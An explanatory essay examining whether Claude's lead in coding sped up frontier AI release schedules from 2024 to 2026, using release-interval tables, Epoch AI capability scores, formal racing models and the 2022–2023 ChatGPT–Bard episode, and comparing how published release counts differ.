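# The release pace of frontier coding models, 2024 to 2026, as evidence of a faster AI race

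## The question, and Claude's position in coding

Large language models are programs trained on very large amounts of text, including computer code, to produce text and code themselves. A handful of companies build the most capable ones, which the industry calls frontier models. OpenAI makes ChatGPT and the GPT models behind it. Google makes Gemini, xAI makes Grok, and Meta made the Llama series before it moved on to Muse Spark. Four Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai, are some months behind, mostly with open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone may download and run. Anthropic makes Claude. Former OpenAI employees founded the company in 2021 because they worried about the technology's safety.

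Between 2024 and 2026, the leading AI companies released new models at shorter and shorter intervals, and they built many of them mainly for programming. (A model's release is the first day outside users can access it, whether through an app, an API or a download.) Programmers preferred Claude for much of this period, and people disagree about whether that preference helps explain the faster releases.

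The disagreement is sharper than a normal dispute about product launches because of Anthropic's founding purpose. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes a company that grew out of the fear that AI could end humanity, is now public and worth $1 trillion, and is losing allies who helped build it. If Anthropic made its rivals hurry, it added to the danger its founders wanted to reduce.

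### The charge and the reply

Much of the argument draws on Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (March 2023). In it, Anthropic said it generally doesn't publish its research on making models more capable, because "we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress". It had trained the first Claude in the spring of 2022, kept it for safety research, and begun to offer it to others only once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. Anthropic also admitted that safety research on large models might speed up the arrival of dangerous systems, but said that a laboratory too cautious to build large models would end up studying systems far behind the frontier.

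None of this is a promise about launch dates. The sentence about not wishing to speed things up gives a reason for keeping research private, and the passage on the first Claude describes a decision already made. Still, a reader in 2023 could fairly have concluded that Anthropic did not mean to set the pace.

A commenter on a forum copy of *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety* thought that OpenAI and Anthropic were speeding up AI progress by racing each other. An Anthropic employee had told the commenter that the company wanted to stay near the front of the field, but not at the very front, to avoid speeding up the race. The commenter thought Claude was nonetheless ahead of every other model available to the public.

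Shaya Zarkesh made a similar argument in an open letter to his former colleagues on 1 December 2026. He had started at Anthropic in October 2024 and went on to run the team that built infrastructure for its researchers. According to Faisal (2026), in *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Says the Lab's 'Only We Can Do AI Safely' Stance*, Zarkesh traces the problem to the belief that Anthropic must lead on capabilities because no other laboratory will take the right precautions. He says this belief has accelerated the race and made cooperation between laboratories harder. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, the pseudonymous CA23 (2026) infers from the company's conduct that it plans to race to build the most capable AI it thinks it can control, then use its lead to do alignment research, the work of making AI systems pursue what people intend. CA23 expects the lead to be under a month, which would leave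 little time for that research, but grants that Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices.

Zarkesh and CA23 mostly describe Anthropic's motives. A claim about coding also needs evidence that a rival felt pressure, which Axios' *The race to catch Claude* (2026) provides. It reported in February 2026 that enthusiasm for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent (a program that lets a model read, write and run code over many steps), had intensified the pressure on OpenAI, which had launched a competing version of its Codex app that month. The article also reports that Anthropic softened its main safety pledge, arguing that such pledges fail when rivals make none, so the pressure evidently ran in both directions.

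Holden Karnofsky gives the fullest version of the reply. He co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and joined Anthropic in 2025, and he explained his view that July in an 80,000 Hours interview, *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*. He rejects the idea that every company would like to slow down and races only because it fears the others. He thinks too many of them don't believe in the risks or are willing to accept them. These companies would be delighted if Anthropic withdrew, he says, because they would have a better chance of winning and an easier time hiring. Even if everyone who shares his view of the danger stayed away from AI companies, he expects "a slight slowing down, but not a large slowing down". He thinks most of that would come from the loss of skilled people working on capabilities. He expects very little to come from the remaining companies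 relaxing, which is his main disagreement with the critics.

Karnofsky offers no measurement to support this judgement, and he has a large financial interest in Anthropic's success, since his wife co-founded the company and is its president. His picture of the rivals also looks less complete than it did in 2025. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay urging the whole industry to slow the rate at which it improves its models. *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026), a hostile commentary, reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all agreed within hours. They give up nothing by agreeing until somebody acts on it, but one wouldn't expect people with no wish to slow down to agree.

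Amodei's own defence is different. Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*, reports that Amodei stands by a "race to the top", the idea that a company which competes well and behaves carefully will raise the others' standards. He pointed out that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model for four months and had turned away firms under Chinese control. These examples are evidence of how Anthropic has competed, but they don't show whether other companies moved faster because of Anthropic.

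Some people don't fully hold either position. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, had also worked at OpenAI. He called Anthropic by far the more responsible of the two companies and did not think it was cutting corners. But the structure of the race frightens him, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Researcher Quits*. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026) credits the company with a relatively strong but still inadequate safety culture, and remarks that its very good models are not entirely a good thing.

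Hardly anyone in this debate disputes that Anthropic competes hard. The main question is what OpenAI, Google and other developers would have released, and when, if Claude had been worse at programming. Nobody can observe that, but release dates offer an indirect test. The test is limited because a company can also release more often by dividing the same progress into smaller updates.

### Claude's releases and its lead

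The table lists Anthropic's main releases from mid-2024. It leaves out the smaller Haiku models and Sonnet 4.6, which was weaker than Opus 4.6, released twelve days earlier. The scores, and the dates up to June 2026, come from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines the results of many benchmarks into one number for general ability, on a scale set so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150. The last column names a higher-scoring rival model released on or before the same day.

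| Release | Date | Days since previous | ECI | Higher-scoring rival |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20 June 2024 | – | 130.0 | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, update | 22 October 2024 | 124 | 134.3 | o1-mini, 136.6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 February 2025 | 125 | 141.8 | o1, 142.7 |
| Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | 22 May 2025 | 87 | 143.1 (Opus) | o3, 147.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2025 | 75 | 144.3 | o3, 147.1 |
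| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | 55 | 146.9 | GPT-5, 150.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 56 | 149.6 | Gemini 3 Pro, 153.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | 73 | 155.6 | GPT-5.3-Codex, 155.9 (same day) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 16 April 2026 | 70 | 156.3 | GPT-5.4 Pro, 157.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28 May 2026 | 42 | 158.3 | GPT-5.5 Pro, 161.3 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | 12 | 161.0 | GPT-5.5 Pro, 161.3 |
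| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July 2026 | 45 | – | – |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 22 September 2026 | 60 | – | – |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | by 9 November 2026 | at most 48 | – | – |

Anthropic clearly got faster, though not steadily. The gap between releases fell from about four months to under two during 2025, widened again to 73 and 70 days, and then dropped. The 12-day gap before Fable 5 is a little misleading, because Fable was a new, stronger tier sold alongside Opus. (US export controls took it off the market three days after release, and it returned on 1 July.) The gaps between Opus releases alone, from Opus 4.5 onwards, are 73, 70, 42, 57 and 60 days, a much weaker trend.

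Another count shows the gaps between releases shrinking faster. 新智元's *平均6天一个新旗舰！大模型更新快到人类跟不上了* (2026) puts Anthropic's average gap at 46 days in the first half of 2026 and 26 days in the second half up to late September. The article, from a Chinese technology outlet, is also the source for the Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 dates. It counts eight flagship models for the year to 22 September, where the table has six. One model missing from the table is Fable 5.1, which was already out when the article appeared, but the article does not give its release date. Including it would shorten at least one of the last three gaps.

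Claude rarely led on general ability. In the summer of 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about the same as OpenAI's GPT-4o, whose August version scored 129.1. OpenAI's o1-preview passed it on 12 September with 135.9, and from then until June 2026 every main Claude release had a higher-scoring rival, though some of the margins were tiny. Epoch AI's uncertainty ranges for Fable 5 (158.2 to 169.2) and GPT-5.5 Pro (158.4 to 170.3) overlap almost entirely, so the two models were effectively tied. Fable 5 did beat the standard GPT-5.5, which scored 158.6.

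The evidence for Claude's lead in coding comes from reports by programmers and people in the industry. The lead looks firmest from late 2025 to early 2026. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* describes a near-consensus among insiders in those months that Anthropic had pulled ahead in the areas that mattered. In *Three LLM inflection points in twelve months*, the programmer Willison (2026) writes that he did not rely on Claude Code day to day after it came out with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, because he had to correct it too often. With Opus 4.5, in November, the first result was generally right. He adds that OpenAI's GPT-5.1 models did much the same for Codex that month, which suggests the lead was narrower than its reputation.

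The case is weaker for the months before November 2025, when Claude Code shaped what people expected of a coding agent but did not yet work reliably for someone like Willison. In the second half of 2026, Claude again has close competitors. Willison was using Fable 5.2 by 9 November and got an extraordinary amount done with it that month, but he puts OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in the same class as the Fable models. On one web-programming leaderboard that 新智元 cites from September, Opus 5.5, Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol tied for first at 97%.

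A model can lead in coding and still rank second on the ECI, since Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may score low on the general index while being very capable in its own field. Reputation may be a better measure for judging which company hurried the others, because rivals lose customers to the product that programmers believe is best.

### What racing means

In this dispute, racing means that a company develops or releases models sooner and less carefully than it otherwise would because a rival might get ahead. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) is the standard formal treatment.

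In their model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team receives a random capability *c* between 0 and a maximum μ, then chooses only its level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (every precaution). The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, wins. Its AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team can therefore raise its score by taking fewer precautions.

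How much a team will drop depends on how badly it wants to win. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. A team with *e* = 0 does not care who wins, while a team with *e* = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If one team shaves a small amount ε off its safety, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to it. Against that, it adds a risk of ε in the one case in *n* where it would have won anyway. Gain and loss balance at

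*s* = μ / (*e* × *n*)

with full safety wherever the formula gives 1 or more. Set μ and *e* both to 1, and two teams run a 50% chance of disaster, four teams 75% and five teams 80%. Halve the enmity among the five and the figure falls to 60%.

Risk therefore rises with more teams, with more enmity, and when corner-cutting counts for more than skill (a low μ). More surprisingly, it also rises when teams have more information about each other. If every team can see every other team's capability, the leader takes only as much care as its lead over the runner-up allows. Its safety equals that lead divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1. With two teams and the same settings as before, this raises the chance of disaster from 50% to about 67%. However, extra teams can lower the risk if each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a good deal, because the winner is then less likely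 to be a weak team that cut corners.

These percentages are worthless as forecasts, but their pattern is relevant to the dispute. In the no-information case, adding a fifth competitor increases the risk, as Anthropic's critics would expect. But the risk rises only from 75% to 80%, which is closer to Karnofsky's view of how much one company can change once several others are already racing.

However, the model doesn't include time, so it predicts less care but doesn't directly predict release dates. In the no-information case, all the teams cut their precautions equally, so the most capable team wins, just as it would have if no team had cut them. Less care implies earlier launches only if we also assume that care takes time. *To regulate or not* (2019) makes that assumption. In its model, teams must complete a number of development rounds, and those that follow safety precautions have higher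 costs and move more slowly. The assumption is reasonable for AI companies, which test models before launch, but it means that a short interval between releases is only indirect evidence of racing. Better tools or more computing power would also shorten intervals, without any loss of care.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises two later models that deal with speed itself. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that splitting an industry among more firms shifts a fixed pool of resources towards speed. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms choose how fast to advance under a shared risk of disaster. Low risk sustains perpetual racing and high risk rules it out, which fits Karnofsky's account if "risk" means the risk the companies believe in. Hidden capabilities make it harder for the firms to hold a slower pace, so secrecy is harmful in this model, whereas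 it helped in the 2013 model.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides some evidence on who cuts corners. Volunteers chose between safe and unsafe development while watching an opponent. They responded to the opponent's previous move, and those who were behind chose the unsafe option more often. Volunteers in a game are in a very different position from a company with billions of dollars at stake. But if the result carries over, Claude's lead should have put the most pressure to cut corners on the companies that were furthest behind it in coding and still hoped to catch up.

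### Four predictions

If Claude's lead in coding drove the pace, each rival's record should show it in four ways.

1. The rival's per-lab intervals, meaning the days between its own successive releases of the same class, should shorten after Claude's gains. The natural dates to check are February 2025 (Claude Code), November 2025 (Opus 4.5) and June 2026 (Fable 5). Gaps that were already shrinking at the same rate before those dates count for nothing.

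2. Its coding-focused releases should speed up more than its other releases, since programmers were the customers it stood to lose. If small models and general chat models sped up just as much, a cause common to the whole industry becomes more likely.

3. Its launch dates should cluster around Anthropic's, and preferably just after them. No company can train a frontier model in a week, but it can bring forward one that is nearly finished. Clusters need careful reading, because they don't show who moved first. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex came out on the same day, and Opus 4.5 followed Google's Gemini 3 Pro by six days. With this many launches in a year, some will also coincide by accident.

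4. The rival's executives should name Anthropic as the reason. Their silence would prove little, since companies seldom credit a competitor. Naming somebody else is more telling, and there is already one awkward case for the charge: Axios attributes Altman's "code red" of December 2025, his order to speed up development at OpenAI, to pressure from Google.

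## The pace of releases before 2024

All four predictions compare a later release pace with an earlier one, which was slow. Between the middle of 2020 and the end of 2023, OpenAI replaced its most capable general model only two or three times, depending on what counts as a replacement. Few of the programming models that companies built in those years reached outside users.

### Coding models from 2021 to 2023

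OpenAI's Codex was the first coding-focused model that many programmers used. OpenAI made it by training GPT-3, its general model from 2020, on public source code. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) described the work that July. Its authors include Dario Amodei, Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish, who had by then left OpenAI to found Anthropic, so some of Anthropic's founders worked on coding models before Claude existed. Codex first reached programmers that summer in GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as the user types. On 10 August, OpenAI (2021) also began offering it directly to developers in a free private beta.

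In February 2022, DeepMind, Google's London laboratory, announced AlphaCode, a system built for programming contests, where the hard part is working out a method. For each problem, AlphaCode wrote up to millions of candidate programs, then filtered and grouped them to pick a handful to submit. Its March 2022 paper, *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*, put it at roughly the level of the median competitor on the contest site Codeforces. *Programming Is Hard -- Or at Least It Used to Be* (2022) noted that December that DeepMind still offered outsiders no access of any kind. This was normal at the time. *A Systematic Evaluation of Large Language Models of Code* (2022) criticized the lack of public access to the strongest coding models.

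The table lists the main coding models of the period and the general models that programmers used for code.

| Model | Maker | Date | Built for coding? | Outside access |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Codex | OpenAI | 10 August 2021 | Yes | Private beta |
| AlphaCode | DeepMind | February 2022 | Yes | None |
| GPT-3.5, in ChatGPT | OpenAI | 30 November 2022 | No | Free preview |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | 14 March 2023 | No | Subscribers; waiting list for developers |
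| Claude | Anthropic | 14 March 2023 | No | Developers, on request |
| StarCoder | Hugging Face and ServiceNow | 4 May 2023 | Yes | Open weights |
| PaLM 2 | Google | 10 May 2023 | No | In the Bard chatbot |
| Claude 2 | Anthropic | 11 July 2023 | No | App and developers |
| Code Llama | Meta | 24 August 2023 | Yes | Open weights |
| DeepSeek Coder | DeepSeek | 2 November 2023 | Yes | Open weights |
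| GPT-4 Turbo | OpenAI | 6 November 2023 | No | Preview |
| Gemini 1.0 | Google | 6 December 2023 | No | Middle version, in Bard |
| AlphaCode 2 | Google DeepMind | 6 December 2023 | Yes | None |

OpenAI dropped its separate line of coding models. In an e-mail that users posted in the forum thread *Who is still using Codex?*, it announced that it would end developers' access to Codex on 23 March 2023, nine days after GPT-4 came out. It told them to move to GPT-3.5-Turbo, a general model that it considered good enough at code. The last Codex model, code-davinci-002, was already not clearly distinct from the general models, and Microsoft's *Azure OpenAI Service deprecated models* lists it as a GPT-3.5 model. OpenAI revived the Codex name in April 2025 for a coding agent.

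Google sold Codey, a coding version of PaLM 2, to its cloud customers in 2023. The other coding-focused releases that year were the three open-weight models, which came out at intervals of 112 and 70 days. None of them came from OpenAI or Anthropic, the two companies at the centre of the later dispute.

### The intervals

OpenAI made so few flagship releases before 2024 that counting ChatGPT as one reverses the trend. GPT-3 became available to some developers on 11 June 2020, GPT-4 followed 1,006 days (33 months) later, and GPT-4 Turbo came 237 days after that. By this count, OpenAI's release pace had become about four times faster before 2024 began. But ChatGPT gave the public a better model than GPT-3, and if it counts as a flagship release, the intervals are 902, 104 and 237 days, so OpenAI slowed down during 2023.

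Google had no comparable product before 2023. It opened Bard, its answer to ChatGPT, to the public on 21 March 2023, moved it to PaLM 2 after 50 days, and launched Gemini 1.0 210 days after that. The 210-day figure slightly understates the gap between the two models, because Google did not release Ultra, the largest Gemini model, until February 2024, 274 days after PaLM 2.

Anthropic took 119 days between releasing Claude and Claude 2. Its gaps between releases in late 2024 and early 2025 were 124 and 125 days, so its pace hardly changed in its first two years on the market.

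In *The Release Clock*, Segreto (2026) counts eight flagship releases across the industry in 2023, from seven companies. They were 38 days apart on average, with seven gaps over the 267 days from GPT-4 to Gemini 1.0. This pooled average is weak evidence of any one company's pace, and it is sensitive to which models are counted. Adding Code Llama and DeepSeek Coder, which a list of flagships would normally leave out, makes nine gaps and lowers the average to 30 days, close to Segreto's figure of 29 for 2024. A fair comparison would also add the coding models of 2024, but it is a concern that two models can remove most of a year's apparent acceleration.

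### Why the intervals were long

Releases were far apart mostly because each generation needed its own very large training run, with a lot of preparation. When OpenAI launched GPT-4, it said it had spent two years rebuilding its training systems and designing a supercomputer with Microsoft's cloud business. It had trained GPT-3.5 as a test run of that system, and had found and fixed some bugs. It couldn't do much trial and error on a run the size of GPT-4, so it extrapolated from much smaller models. Models trained with one ten-thousandth of the computing power were enough to predict GPT-4's final error rate on a set of OpenAI's own code.

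Training took up only part of the time before a release. OpenAI spent six months making GPT-4 follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. According to OpenAI (2022), the model behind ChatGPT came from a series that finished training in early 2022, most of a year before the public could use it. Anthropic had also held back the first Claude. These delays matter to the dispute because a company under pressure can shorten them without any technical advance and immediately bring release dates forward.

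There were also few companies to apply that pressure. GPT-4 stayed at the top of the ECI for about a year, so OpenAI had no stronger rival pushing it to release a successor. Coding models also made little money. GitHub began charging individual programmers $10 a month for Copilot in June 2022, but Codex itself remained a free trial until OpenAI closed it. Without revenue from Codex, OpenAI had little reason to update it every two months.

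OpenAI was already planning to release more often. In its GPT-4 announcement, it told developers that new model versions would "now be coming out regularly" and promised to support the first version for only three months. These were updates to one model, which are much smaller than a new generation, but OpenAI had adopted the practice by March 2023, when Claude was barely on sale and not yet considered the leading model for programmers. At least some of the later shortening of release intervals therefore continues a policy that Claude's success in coding can't explain.

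### ChatGPT and Bard

Companies paid attention to each other even when releases were slow. The clearest case of one company pushing another to move faster comes from this period, and it began with a product whose maker didn't expect much from it.

OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Altman called it "an early demo" that day, and Willison (2025) cites a Forbes report that OpenAI almost did not release it. Google already had a chatbot model, LaMDA, which it had shown in 2021 and let a small number of people try. At a company meeting in early December, employees asked whether Google had missed its chance. Jeff Dean, the head of its AI division, answered that Google faced far more "reputational risk" from wrong answers than a startup did, and so was moving more conservatively. He wanted to put the technology into products but said it was not ready for a broad launch, according to the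 CNBC report quoted in Slashdot's *Google Execs Warn Company's Reputation Could Suffer If It Moves Too Fast*.

Google abandoned that caution within the month. Grant and Metz reported in December that Google's management had declared a "code red" and that chief executive Sundar Pichai had disrupted the work of many teams to respond to the threat. Google reassigned people from research, Trust and Safety (the department that handles harmful content) and elsewhere to help build and release AI products before a conference in May. In January, the Deccan Herald carried a New York Times report that Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, had returned to review the plans, which included more than 20 new products, a few of them coding tools.

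The January report also describes an internal presentation that made accuracy and safety priorities for Google's planned search chatbot. The presentation set a lower standard for other products, for which Google would try to limit hateful and toxic output without necessarily preventing it. This is unusually explicit written evidence of a company planning to take less care in order to move faster, but it doesn't establish how much testing Google skipped.

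Bard followed quickly. Pichai had promised investors a release "very soon", and Google announced a test version on 6 February 2023, according to Bove (2023), in *The A.I. wars heat up as Google makes a major play against ChatGPT*. Microsoft showed its own chatbot search, built on OpenAI's technology, the next day. Pichai said in Google's *An important next step on our AI journey* that selected testers would start with a small version of LaMDA and that the public would get Bard within weeks. An advertisement for Bard contained a false statement about the James Webb Space Telescope, and Google's parent company lost $100 billion in market value on 8 February, according to Olson (2023), in *Google's AI new chatbot made a $100B mistake in a demo ad*.

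Google employees called the announcement of Bard "rushed" and "botched". At a meeting on 2 March, one wrote that launching AI looked like "a knee-jerk reaction without a strategy". Pichai disagreed, pointing to Google's long record of AI research, but conceded that it was "an intense time". He also said Google had timed the announcement partly because the news might leak once outsiders began testing Bard. Elias (2023), in *Google execs tell employees in testy all-hands meeting*, reports that Bard's product lead kept insisting it had not launched yet. Bard opened to the public nineteen days after the meeting and 111 days after ChatGPT.

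Pichai estimated in 2025 how much sooner this was, saying that in a different world Google would probably have launched its chatbot "maybe a few months down the line", NDTV reported. He thought the product still had many problems when ChatGPT appeared, and that releasing it then would have been risky. He has an obvious interest in making Google look both nearly ready and responsible, so the estimate is rough. Still, it comes from the person in charge, and what-if questions like this usually can't be answered in this debate.

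The episode fits the definition of racing fairly well. Google moved earlier because of a competitor, and its lower bar for some products suggests that it took less care. The competitor was OpenAI, though, the business at risk was search advertising, and coding was a minor part of Google's response. Anthropic had no public chatbot at the time, and Pichai's announcement of Bard mentions Anthropic only as a new partner of Google's cloud business.

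In the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI named racing between developers as a risk of releasing GPT-4 and said it had asked expert forecasters how to reduce it. One suggestion was to delay the release by a further six months. OpenAI released the model in March anyway, a week before Bard opened to the public.

### What the early record can support

Google rearranged its work around a rival's product, and OpenAI moved to regular updates, before Claude had any lead in coding. This is good evidence that Anthropic did not start the rush to release models. A critic can still argue that Anthropic sped up an existing race, which is the more serious charge.

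Releases before 2024 are poor evidence of how much the pace later increased. OpenAI had one line of coding models and shut it down, Anthropic had none, and DeepMind released neither version of AlphaCode. Because this baseline is close to zero, a company that released two coding models in 2025 would show a very large proportional increase, whatever its reasons. Testing the prediction that coding releases should speed up more than others therefore requires a comparison within 2024 to 2026, when there are enough releases of both types.

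For most of 2023 the other companies were trying to catch up with GPT-4, and their release dates partly reflect how long that took. Once several companies had models of similar strength, they had more reason to release small updates, because a small update could change which model was ahead. The intervals between releases would probably have shortened then even if the new competitors had been no better at programming than GPT-4.

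## How releases are counted, and why the counts disagree

Published counts for 2026 put the average gap between AI releases at anywhere from a day and a half to three weeks, although they cover mostly the same companies and overlapping months. They differ because the people who compiled them chose different companies, models and averages. Anyone using release dates as evidence of racing has to sort out those choices first.

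### The published counts

The investment firm ARK used data from Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, to find the median gap between releases by five US companies. The median gap was 37.5 days in 2023, 13.5 in 2024, 17 in 2025, and 11 in 2026 up to 28 April.

In Segreto's count, the average gap between releases kept falling after 2024, to 14 days in 2025 and 8 days in 2026 up to 16 July. The count covers OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI, Meta, DeepSeek and Moonshot. It includes only flagship text and reasoning models, and a family of models launched on one day counts as one release.

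SwiftAlerts' *Plotting AI model release cadence* (2026) compares companies by their major releases in the year to June 2026, counting six by Anthropic, five by OpenAI, four by Google, two by DeepSeek and none by Meta. It concludes that Anthropic and OpenAI sped up and the other three did not. Ethan Mollick, whose remark prompted the post, attributes this pattern to AI helping its own makers. Google was nearly flat through 2025, then released a burst of models in the spring of 2026, which SwiftAlerts treats as catching up.

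In *Honestly, Who Buys SOTA?*, the investor Tunguz (2026) used the Artificial Analysis catalogue to count new models from the major companies. He found about 20 a month since November 2025, with no trend up or down.

Keenable's *From one frontier model every 17 days to one every 4* (2026) is a machine-written report on ten companies. Its release dates come from a third party's public tracker, and its average gap between releases is the number of days in each year divided by the number of releases that year (21, 55 and 84).

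| Count | Companies | Models counted | Average | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ARK | 5 | – | Median | 37.5 | 13.5 | 17 | 11 (to 28 April) |
| Segreto | 7 | Flagships | Mean | 38 | 29 | 14 | 8 (to 16 July) |
| SwiftAlerts | 5 | Major versions | Mean | – | – | – | 21 (year to June) |
| Keenable | 10 | Every model in the tracker | Mean | 17.4 | 6.6 | 4.3 | 3.9 (to 31 July) |
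| Tunguz | "Major labs" | Every model in the catalogue | Mean | – | – | – | 1.5 (from November 2025) |

The 21-day figure for SwiftAlerts comes from adding up its five yearly totals, which make 17 releases. The 2026 figures for Keenable and Tunguz are similar conversions.

ARK and Segreto nearly match for 2023 but disagree about the direction of change in 2025. This may be partly because ARK uses the median gap between launches and Segreto uses the mean. Launches tend to bunch, which lowers the median relative to the mean. If five launches have gaps of 2, 3, 5 and 70 days, the mean gap is 20 days and the median is 4. Even if launches were timed completely at random, the median would be about 69% of the mean. The median can therefore rise or fall as launches become less or more bunched, even if the number of launches per year stays the same.

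Tunguz's flat line is easier to reconcile with the others. His sample begins in November 2025, so it can't show a speed-up that happened before then. It also includes every small variant, so the number of flagship releases could rise while the total stays steady.

### Pooling several companies

Most of these figures are pooled intervals, the number of days between successive releases by any company in the group. A pooled interval shrinks when companies join the group, even if no company releases models more often.

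If five companies each release a model every 150 days, together they make five releases in that time, so the pooled gap is 30 days. With ten such companies, the pooled gap falls to 15 days, although each company still takes 150. In general, if *n* companies each release a model every *g* days, the pooled gap is *g*/*n* days.

Segreto thinks the pooled trend is largely a composition effect of this kind. Composition does explain why the pooled gap is so much shorter than any one company's gap, but it explains little of the fall since 2024. Segreto's pooled gap shrank by a factor of 3.6 from 2024 to 2026. Six of Segreto's seven companies were already releasing models in 2024, according to an independent list of 47 releases in Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2026). The arrival of the seventh would shorten the gap by a factor of 7/6, or about 1.2. The rest has to come from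 companies releasing more often. In Segreto's own figures, the gap between releases fell from 103 days to 35 at OpenAI and from 116 to 29 at Anthropic.

The other five companies seem to have sped up about as much. Without OpenAI and Anthropic, Segreto's totals rise from roughly six releases a year in 2024 to more than twenty in 2026. This doesn't fit well with SwiftAlerts' account of two companies pulling away from the rest, though Segreto's group also includes xAI and Moonshot.

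Newcomers matter much more for comparisons with 2023. In Björkegren's list, Alibaba, Mistral and xAI first released models in the second half of that year, and DeepSeek followed in 2024.

### What counts as a release

Companies often launch a model in several sizes. Epoch AI has scores for 17 OpenAI models from 2025, which came out on ten different days, and only about five of them were flagships in the ordinary sense. OpenAI therefore released a model about every three weeks that year if all 17 are counted, or about every ten weeks if only the flagships are.

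Previews cause a similar problem. Epoch AI's database has five dates for Gemini 2.5 Pro, from an experimental version on 25 March 2025 to the finished version on 17 June. Counting only the first day outsiders could use the model gives one release, in March. Announcement dates are worse, because a company can announce a model long before releasing it. OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024 and released it 117 days later, so o3 counts as a 2024 or a 2025 model depending on the date used. Björkegren, who uses announcement dates where he can find them, dates Google's Bard six weeks before the public could use it.

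SwiftAlerts leaves out point releases so that companies get no credit for inflating version numbers, but version numbers are a poor guide to how much a model improved. Claude Opus 4 scored only 1.3 points more on the ECI than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while Opus 4.6 scored 6 points more than Opus 4.5. The rule is also hard to apply consistently. SwiftAlerts describes Meta's releases as Llama 1 to Llama 4 and counts seven of them, a total that is difficult to reach without including Llama 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3.

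SwiftAlerts and Segreto both overlooked Meta's Muse Spark, which Epoch AI lists on 8 April 2026. SwiftAlerts wrote on 20 June 2026 that Meta had not shipped a frontier model since Llama 4 in April 2025, and Segreto repeated the claim in July. Muse Spark 1.1 followed on 9 July, a week before Segreto's count ends. Most likely, both were looking for another Llama and missed the change of name.

Including Muse Spark raises SwiftAlerts' count for Meta's last year from zero releases to one. One a year is still slow, so the mistake doesn't overturn the finding that Meta had fallen behind by June, but Meta had started releasing again. An error that badly distorts one company's record can barely change an industry-wide figure. The two missing models would change Segreto's pooled average by less than a day.

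Finally, a count that stops partway through a year depends on whether it stops in a busy week, and Segreto's stops in a very busy one. On 17 July 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) marked six new models from the previous eight days on its chart. An incomplete period can also make releases appear to slow down. LM Market Cap's *Model Release Velocity*, a tracker that counts models of every kind, lists 59 for September 2026, 34 for October and 8 for November, but the November figure almost certainly covers only part of the month. The tracker also lists Meta twice under different spellings, so it is not a good basis for precise claims.

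### Counting only the advances

Counting only the releases that took the lead avoids many of these problems. Epoch AI did this by recording which model had the highest ECI score on each day. GPT-4 led for 352 days. Since then, 17 models have taken the lead, starting with Claude 3 Opus in February 2024. Their median time in the lead was about seven weeks, and the longest was o1's, at 98 days.

The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reported that the lead had "changed hands 17 times" since Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4. That is slightly wrong, because the 17 include Claude 3 Opus. More importantly, "changed hands" suggests that a rival took the lead each time. Epoch AI's September 2026 scores also show 17 leading models since GPT-4, but eight of them were OpenAI models that replaced other OpenAI models.

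Merging those runs makes the lead look more stable. Between 29 February 2024 and 9 June 2026, a company's median stay at the top was 78 days. OpenAI led for about 80% of that time, Anthropic for 15% and Google for 5%. On general ability, OpenAI usually launched its next leading model while it was still ahead. This is evidence against the idea that OpenAI released models only when a rival passed it, though it may still have been under pressure from a rival that was close behind, or ahead in coding.

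These results depend on very small margins. Epoch AI counts any increase as a new lead, and GPT-5 Pro took the lead from GPT-5 by 0.3 points. Epoch AI also recalculates old scores as new results come in, and Claude Fable 5 went from just behind GPT-5.5 Pro in earlier scores to just ahead of it in the September ones.

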